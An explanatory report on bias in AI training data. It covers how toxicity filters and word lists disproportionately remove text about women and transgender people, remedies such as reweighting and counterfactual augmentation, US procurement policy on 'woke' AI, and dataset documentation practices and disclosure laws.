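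For every word list and toxicity classifier, the group that lost the largest share was a group of women. Some of this filtering worked as intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common occupations for Western women in the unfiltered pages.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters reduce harmful text but also make vulnerable groups rarer in the data. Their figures support this, but the effect was small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The imbalance already on the web was far larger than what this filter added. The Reddit-based filter raised women's share to 24.7%. However, these averages cover only people well known enough to be in the database, so they could hide bigger losses for smaller groups.

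The two similarity filters could not replace the word lists or toxicity classifiers, because they kept harmful sentences at a higher rate than ordinary ones. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, and the Reddit-based filter kept 55% and 69%. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with one another. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so a developer's choice of classifier also determines what counts as harmful.

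### The 2026 audit

Stranisci and colleagues looked for words that name groups and for names of people. They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, programs that check a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. It also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men.

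The guardrails showed the same pattern. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, flagged 38.1% of transgender mentions and 21.5% of cisgender ones. The other three filters did not show this pattern. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and each of the two classifiers flagged both groups at rates that differed by less than three percentage points.

The researchers calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so a sentence about a transgender person doesn't have a 76.8% chance of removal. Suppose the filters together flag 1,000 of 10,000 sentences about one group and 2,000 of 10,000 about another. If the word list flags 768 of those 1,000 sentences and 970 of those 2,000, its rates are 76.8% and 48.5%, as in the audit. But it has flagged 7.7% of all sentences about the first group and 9.7% of all sentences about the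 second, so it removes more text about the second group. The audit's rates can't rule this out. Earlier research on what word lists delete gives a stronger reason to expect them to remove queer writing.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged, often because it contained practical information or a political opinion. But the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to filtered text in general. The students also disagreed with each other on some sentences (kappa was 0.46), and two people can't represent all the groups involved. Still, the million-page arithmetic suggests that a figure near 88% is plausible for any filter for rare content.

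### Reweighting what is left

In 2022, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, an image generator. Its staff collected a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep, trained classifiers on them, and then improved the classifiers by labelling difficult cases. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI set the thresholds to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless.

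OpenAI tested the filters by training two copies of an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When the prompt was "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

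Reweighting can correct a shift in group balance caused by filtering. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and a filter keeps 90% of the pictures of men and 80% of the pictures of women. The 50–50 split becomes about 53–47. Weighting each remaining picture of a man by 1/0.9 (about 1.11) and each remaining picture of a woman by 1/0.8 (1.25) during training makes both groups count as 100 again.

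This simple version requires a gender label for every picture and corrects only for gender. OpenAI wanted to correct for anything the filters had made rarer, so it trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set

*weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)*

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the example above, a classifier based only on gender would give women a weight of about 1.06 and men about 0.94. These are smaller than 1.25 and 1.11 but have the same ratio, so they restore the same balance. OpenAI used a weak classifier because a strong one might learn the filters' exact rules instead of the broad kinds of picture they had affected.

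After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures were much closer to those of the unfiltered model.

Reweighting can't replace the pictures that a filter removes. If a filter removes every photograph of women swimming, developers can restore the number of women by counting photographs of women in offices more heavily, but the model still won't learn what women look like when they swim. Weighting eighty pictures to count as a hundred also adds no variety. If a filter kept only one picture in a hundred of some group, each remaining picture would need a weight of 100, which is much like showing the model the same picture a hundred times. OpenAI found that its generators sometimes copied pictures that had many near-duplicates in the data, so very large weights might cause copying too.

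The weights also did not correct bias that existed before filtering. OpenAI aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already drew CEOs mostly as men. Correcting that imbalance would have required a different target, such as the even split that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used for CLIP, or new pictures from outside the dataset.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images. One reason, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), was to reduce the filters' bias against pictures of women. By default, the model produced images of people who were disproportionately white, young and female. OpenAI then had ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to specify a wider range of people, a correction made after training.

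### Swapping and rewriting

In counterfactual augmentation, a program copies each training sentence that mentions a group, replaces the words for that group with words for another, and adds the copy to the training data. If 80 sentences call an engineer "he" and 20 call one "she", adding the swapped copies gives 100 of each. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced pronouns instead of adding copies, which narrowed a model's gender gap but did not close it.

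The method treats the words for two groups as interchangeable, but often they aren't. The English word "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so a program has to work out its grammatical role before swapping it. In Spanish, the program must also change articles and adjectives. Swapping also turns "male nurse" into "female nurse", a phrase few people would write.

Some swapped sentences are also false. A program that reverses the genders in a history of women's suffrage will produce an account of men campaigning for a vote that women already had. Developers can exempt sentences about history or biology, but then someone has to decide which sentences qualify, and the exempt text keeps its original skew. Swapping racial terms is harder still, because many words for racial groups have other meanings. Switching "Black" and "white" in an article about segregation would also reverse who oppressed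 whom.

A swap changes only the words on the program's list. It leaves other signs of gender unchanged, just as changing "Peter" to "Petra" on a résumé leaves career breaks unchanged. Swapping "he" and "she" also adds no text about people who are neither men nor women.

Another option is to rewrite harmful passages and keep the rest of the document. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a language model to find toxic phrases in training text and replace them with milder ones that keep the meaning. Training GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, on the rewritten text reduced its probability of producing toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18. Rewriting could preserve a document about transgender people that a word list would delete. However, the rewriting model could classify a slur that the writer had reclaimed as toxic, and replacing it would remove part of the writer's voice.

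### Can toxic data be useful?

Some researchers think developers should leave more toxic text in the data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, found that filtering involves a trade-off with a model's performance, including its ability to recognise toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) later went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, arguing that a model pretrained on some toxic data can end up less toxic once developers have corrected it.

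A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so the directions that represent different concepts overlap. Toxicity's overlap is its largest cosine similarity to any other concept, ignoring minus signs, so it ranges from 0 to 1. This overlap affects steering, a way to correct a model by pushing its internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it writes. With an overlap of 0.8, a push of 10 units also moves the model 8 units along an unrelated concept, which can damage its writing. With an overlap of 0.2, it moves only 2 units. In a very small artificial model, a rare pattern overlapped less with other patterns when researchers added more examples of it.

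They then trained versions of a language model with 1 billion parameters on C4, adding text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The table gives the toxicity of the models' replies to ToxiGen prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
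| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the model worse when no correction was applied. It helped with every kind of correction, but the gain from fine-tuning was small, and strong steering left the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. With steering, about 10% 4chan text worked best, and larger amounts made toxicity rise again.

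The experiment doesn't establish that a model needs abusive posts in its training data. Google had cleaned C4 with the Shutterstock list, so the "clean" model's training data also lacked much ordinary writing about sex and sexuality. Perhaps restoring that writing, or adding articles that discuss and criticise abuse, would have helped as much as adding 4chan posts did. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, which can mistake reclaimed slurs for insults. A model with low toxicity can also still be biased, for example by always referring to engineers as men.

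Research on model quality poses a second challenge to filtering. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that "the best data filter is no data filter", provided that developers have enough computing power. They compared a sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens to five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version once they had trained for long enough. Larger models even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order. The researchers suggest that a big enough model can keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text.

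They estimate that for an entire archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on the unfiltered version would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations before it outperformed training on the filtered one. That is roughly 2,000 times as many operations as in the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important when computing power is limited.

Mohri and colleagues' filters selected for general quality, and their main measure was how well a model predicted text. A model can get better at predicting web text by learning its stereotypes, so the result is not evidence that unfiltered models are less biased. They also expect false statements to do harm if there are enough of them, as when the training data repeats many times that Copenhagen is the capital of France. They found few documents that contradicted textbook facts, but stereotypes may be more common. Pictures across the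 web make women look younger than men, for example, and nothing would lead a bigger model to treat that pattern as noise.

The case for filtering is strongest when the unwanted material is narrow. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological weapons produced models without that knowledge, and that the safeguard was hard for others to undo. It suggests that this works because precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, and that filtering won't work as well against toxicity. Stereotypes probably resemble toxicity in this respect, since a model can apparently learn a link between two words even from documents that don't contain both.

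Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Models trained this way were easier to teach to refuse questions on the filtered subject, while filtering whole documents worked less well. Rathi and Radford note, however, that toxicity is harder to filter than a subject like medicine, because the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text.

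Corrections made after pretraining don't protect everyone, because once a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can use the model without the corrections. Li and colleagues' uncorrected model was more toxic when its training data included 4chan text. Training on toxic text and correcting the model afterwards therefore suits a company that controls how people use its model better than one that releases the parameters. For a public release, it is safer to remove the worst abuse from the training data but keep other writing that uses the same words.

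### The politics of choosing data

Any choice about how to filter or weight training data, including the choice of a quality filter, reflects someone's view of what a model should learn. Critics of rebalancing conclude from this that curators impose their politics on everyone who uses the model.

In July 2025, President Trump made a version of this objection federal policy. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology and objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", as quoted in the explainer *AI Meets DEI*. Read broadly, that wording could cover reweighting data so that a model draws more female CEOs.

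The order has two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director told agencies how to apply these principles. New contracts must address compliance, and agencies can ask sellers what they did in pretraining that affects factual accuracy and what their bias tests found. The instructions don't prescribe any filter or balance between groups. They expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

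The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, but Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) describes the instructions as closer to ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the instructions let sellers evaluate their own models and subject existing contracts to little scrutiny.

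Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and instead asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that this phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The order itself remains in force. A Pentagon memo of 20 October states that compliance is mandatory and supplies model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on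 AI procurements*).

No dataset is neutral, as the objection says, but that is equally true of data that nobody has rebalanced. Leaving the web as it is gives more influence to whoever posted most, and a government that tests models for one kind of ideology is also choosing what they should express. Some changes are easier to defend than others. OpenAI used weights to restore the original proportions of its data after its own filter had shifted them. A developer who wants half of all pictured CEOs to be women needs a different argument, because women are not half of the CEOs in either the original data or the actual workforce. But someone who asks for a picture of "a ceo" hasn't asked a factual question, so accuracy doesn't require the model to copy the workforce either.

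## Documenting datasets

Every dataset reflects its makers' choices, so its users need to know what those choices were. Documentation records where the data came from, what the makers removed and who assigned the labels. Writing it can lead the makers to notice a problem while they can still fix it. Other developers can use it to judge whether the data suit their purpose, and outsiders such as regulators and journalists can use it to check a company's work. But documentation doesn't change the data, so it reduces bias only if someone acts on it.

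### Datasheets and data statements

An electronic component such as a capacitor comes with a datasheet that lists its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should have one too. Its questions follow the order of the work, starting with why the makers created the dataset and who paid for it, then covering its contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance.

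Many of the questions concern bias. If the dataset is a sample, the makers explain whether it represents the larger set and how they checked. They describe any groups it identifies, such as age groups, and how common each one is. They also report whether the people in the data consented, and name any tasks it should not be used for. Gebru and colleagues advise makers to read all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans.

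The researchers refined the questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no. Teams also tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread those questions through the form.

In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, a format for documenting language data. A data statement describes the variety of language in the dataset, the people who wrote or spoke it, the people who labelled it and the setting it came from. Gebru and colleagues note that Bender and Friedman thought the labellers' native language or socioeconomic status could be worth recording. The datasheet covers who collected the data and what they earned, but has no question about the labellers' backgrounds.

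### A datasheet for an invented toxicity dataset

Suppose a company collects 50,000 posts to train a toxicity filter. A short form that combines the two formats might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you make the dataset? | To train a filter that hides toxic comments on a news site. |
| How did you choose the posts? | We searched one social network for 200 insults and slurs. |
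| What language are they in? | American English. We did not record dialect. |
| Who labelled them? | 40 online workers in the United States, four of them Black. |
| How did you settle disagreements? | Three workers rated each post and the majority won. We did not keep the individual votes. |
| What should nobody use it for? | Moderating posts in other languages. |

A careful reader can tell that, because the company searched for particular words, the data will contain few ordinary posts and little abuse that avoids those words. The filter may therefore miss polite-sounding abuse and treat any slur as toxic, even one the writer has reclaimed.

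The reader can also work out who decided the labels. If the company assigned workers at random, only about 28% of the posts had at least one Black annotator, and about 2% had two or more, enough to decide the vote. Annotators who weren't Black would then have decided nearly all the labels on posts in African American English, which annotators have tended to rate as more toxic. The company didn't keep the votes, so nobody can recount them.

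However, the form can't show how many labels are wrong. Perhaps 2,000 of the posts are in African American English, and the workers labelled 600 of these toxic even though most speakers of the dialect would consider them harmless. The company can't report this 30% error rate because it recorded neither the dialect of the posts nor the opinions of enough speakers. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that finding bias often requires demographic labels that dataset makers don't have, sometimes because they are protecting people's privacy.

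The form also depends on the company's honesty and on what it thought to mention. If the company had written that 20 of its workers were Black, a reader could not have discovered the mistake. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

### Whether people write and use documentation

Karen Boyd tested datasheets in a 2021 experiment with machine learning engineers, some of whom received one along with their training data. Boyd concluded that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical issues in the data. This supports one step in the argument for documentation, but an engineer who notices a problem still needs the time, the authority and a better dataset to act on it. The experiment also depended on someone having already written a datasheet.

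Many datasets have no documentation. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets and models, provides a template for a "dataset card", a page that describes a dataset. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with any text, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

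The popular cards contained little about bias. The template's section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up just 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards. When makers did fill in this section, they wrote about 98 words on average. Some of these entries were specific, such as a warning that for most languages in a set of recordings, fewer than half the speakers were women.

Hugging Face has grown much larger since then. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets on the site, only 10.2% of which had a language tag. Some of the others contain no language, and some may name their language elsewhere on the card, so the share that leave their language undocumented is smaller than 90%. Still, a search by language will miss most of the datasets.

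*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared 100 datasets from four sites and found the most complete documentation on Hugging Face and the least complete in the UCI repository. Hugging Face's documentation template may have helped, but so may the age of the datasets. All 25 from Hugging Face had been updated since the start of 2021, and none of the 25 from UCI had.

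### Missing facts about annotators

Hate-speech datasets are hard to document well because their labels can depend on who the annotators were. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 such datasets in 36 languages. For 78 of them (58%), the makers reported nothing about the annotators' demographics. Makers reported age and gender most often, for 33 datasets each, but reported sexual orientation for only six and political leanings for only three.

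Other basic facts were missing. Twenty-three datasets came without a definition of hate speech, and for 69 it was unclear how, or whether, anyone had checked the quality of the labels. At least 48 datasets used a majority vote to decide labels. Without the individual votes or any information about the voters, a developer can't tell whose opinion the majority represents.

Some of these datasets are older than data statements, so the survey doesn't measure how people document new ones. Privacy can also be a good reason to leave demographics out. If a team has three annotators and reports that one is a gay man over 60, his colleagues will know who he is. With a large group of online workers, the dataset's makers can avoid this problem by publishing totals for the whole group. Totals are also most useful for these groups, since researchers often recruit a crowd to get a range of opinions.

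### How open leading developers are

Leading AI companies rarely share their training data, so outsiders depend on what the companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had disclosed each of 100 facts about their main model and how people use it. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. Scores fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new items and stricter versions of some others. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

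Training data was one of the weakest areas. Companies disclosed an average of 31% of the items on how they acquired their data and 15% of those on what the data were like. The second group has five items: the amount of data, the mix of languages, the mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access, and whether the description is detailed enough to recreate the data. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero on all five. At most two, IBM and Writer, disclosed the mix of languages. These scores are for models current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and companies may have documented later models differently.

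IBM got full marks for both groups of items, but that doesn't show that its data represent people fairly. None of the 100 items covers which social groups appear in the training data or which ones the annotators belong to. The closest items cover the mix of languages and the pay, location and protections of the people who produce data. A company could disclose everything on the list without revealing how much of its English text is in African American English.

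Outside researchers can recover some of the missing information. The Data Provenance Initiative, for example, traces where published datasets came from and what their licences allow. But researchers can't do this for a dataset whose name a company has never revealed.

### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

Two laws now require companies to disclose information about their training data. In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The EU's AI Office published a template for these summaries on 24 July 2025, and providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, as *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) explains. Article 53(1)(d) doesn't mention social groups and leaves the details of the summary to the template.

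California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians, free or paid, that developers have released or substantially updated since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics that developers must address. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and amount of data, copyright, the dates of collection, any cleaning, any use of synthetic data, and whether the data contain personal information. None of the topics covers which groups the data represent or who annotated them.

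California nevertheless defends the law partly by arguing that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. So far they have offered little help. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It shows that people helped train the models, but not whether those people resemble the models' users.

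Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block California's training data law in December 2025. It argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It also argues that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to describe how it builds Grok. California replies that it wants only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

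In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must still publish their summaries. Winning this appeal would give xAI only temporary relief while the courts decide whether the law is constitutional. A future law that required facts about social groups would probably face the same objections.

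### Is web-scale data too large to describe?

Datasheets were more practical when a dataset had a few thousand examples. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) points out that many datasets are now far too large to check by hand. Dataset makers also often gather data from websites and can't ask the people in the data who they are.

A dataset's size alone is a weak excuse for not documenting it. A random sample of 1,000 pictures is normally enough to estimate the share that show women to within about 3 percentage points, whether the full dataset has a million pictures or a billion. Sampling works badly for rare groups. If a group appears in one picture in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about nine times in ten. In such cases, software can count the whole dataset, as Girrbach and colleagues did with LAION-400M, but the count should be reported with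 its error rate.

### Do forms become box-ticking?

There is some evidence that developers document ethical problems incompletely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analysed 100 model cards, which document finished models instead of datasets. About 60% discussed bias and fairness, but rarely in depth. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented.

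The template's design may partly explain this neglect. Hugging Face puts biases and social impact in a separate section, an arrangement that led product teams to avoid such questions when Gebru and colleagues tried it. That section contained 2.1% of the text. The layout may not have caused the neglect, since dataset makers may have had little to say about bias. But specific questions are harder to answer with empty phrases. A dataset maker can respond to "Discuss any biases" by writing that all data have limitations, but answering "How many annotators belonged to the groups that the posts insult?" requires a number or an admission that nobody knows.

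### Does disclosure invite lawsuits?

Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about their data, and they note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that publishes its sources may be giving evidence to future plaintiffs. Gebru and colleagues also accept that a datasheet can create legal risks or reveal business secrets, although they believe the benefits are greater.

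Wan and colleagues reply that companies facing similar pressures differ widely in what they disclose, so secrecy is largely a choice. IBM's perfect scores on data partly support this argument. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness more than the public does, and a company that had used riskier sources would have more to lose by disclosing them.

The facts most useful for finding bias are mostly different from those useful in a copyright lawsuit. A company could publish the mix of languages and dialects, the filters it used and the backgrounds of its annotators without listing a single book or website. Publishing these facts would still carry some legal risk, because evidence of bias could help someone bring a discrimination case, but fear of copyright lawsuits doesn't justify withholding information about who labelled the data.

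### Letting models write the documentation

Automation could reduce the work of documenting datasets. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) has language models fill in a dataset's documentation, including social concerns such as bias and privacy. Automated documentation has a low standard to beat, because most of the human-written data cards collected for *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) were incomplete and hard to read.

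Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want makers to think about their choices and change them if necessary. A company that generates a datasheet after finishing the dataset skips this reflection. The objection is weaker for routine facts, because people don't learn much from counting files or copying out a licence. Automating these tasks leaves them more time for the questions that require judgement.

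A program can't recover facts that nobody recorded. If the makers of a hate-speech dataset never asked who their annotators were, a language model that searches their paper can only report that the information is missing or, worse, invent it. Makers have to ask the annotators during labelling and keep each person's votes.
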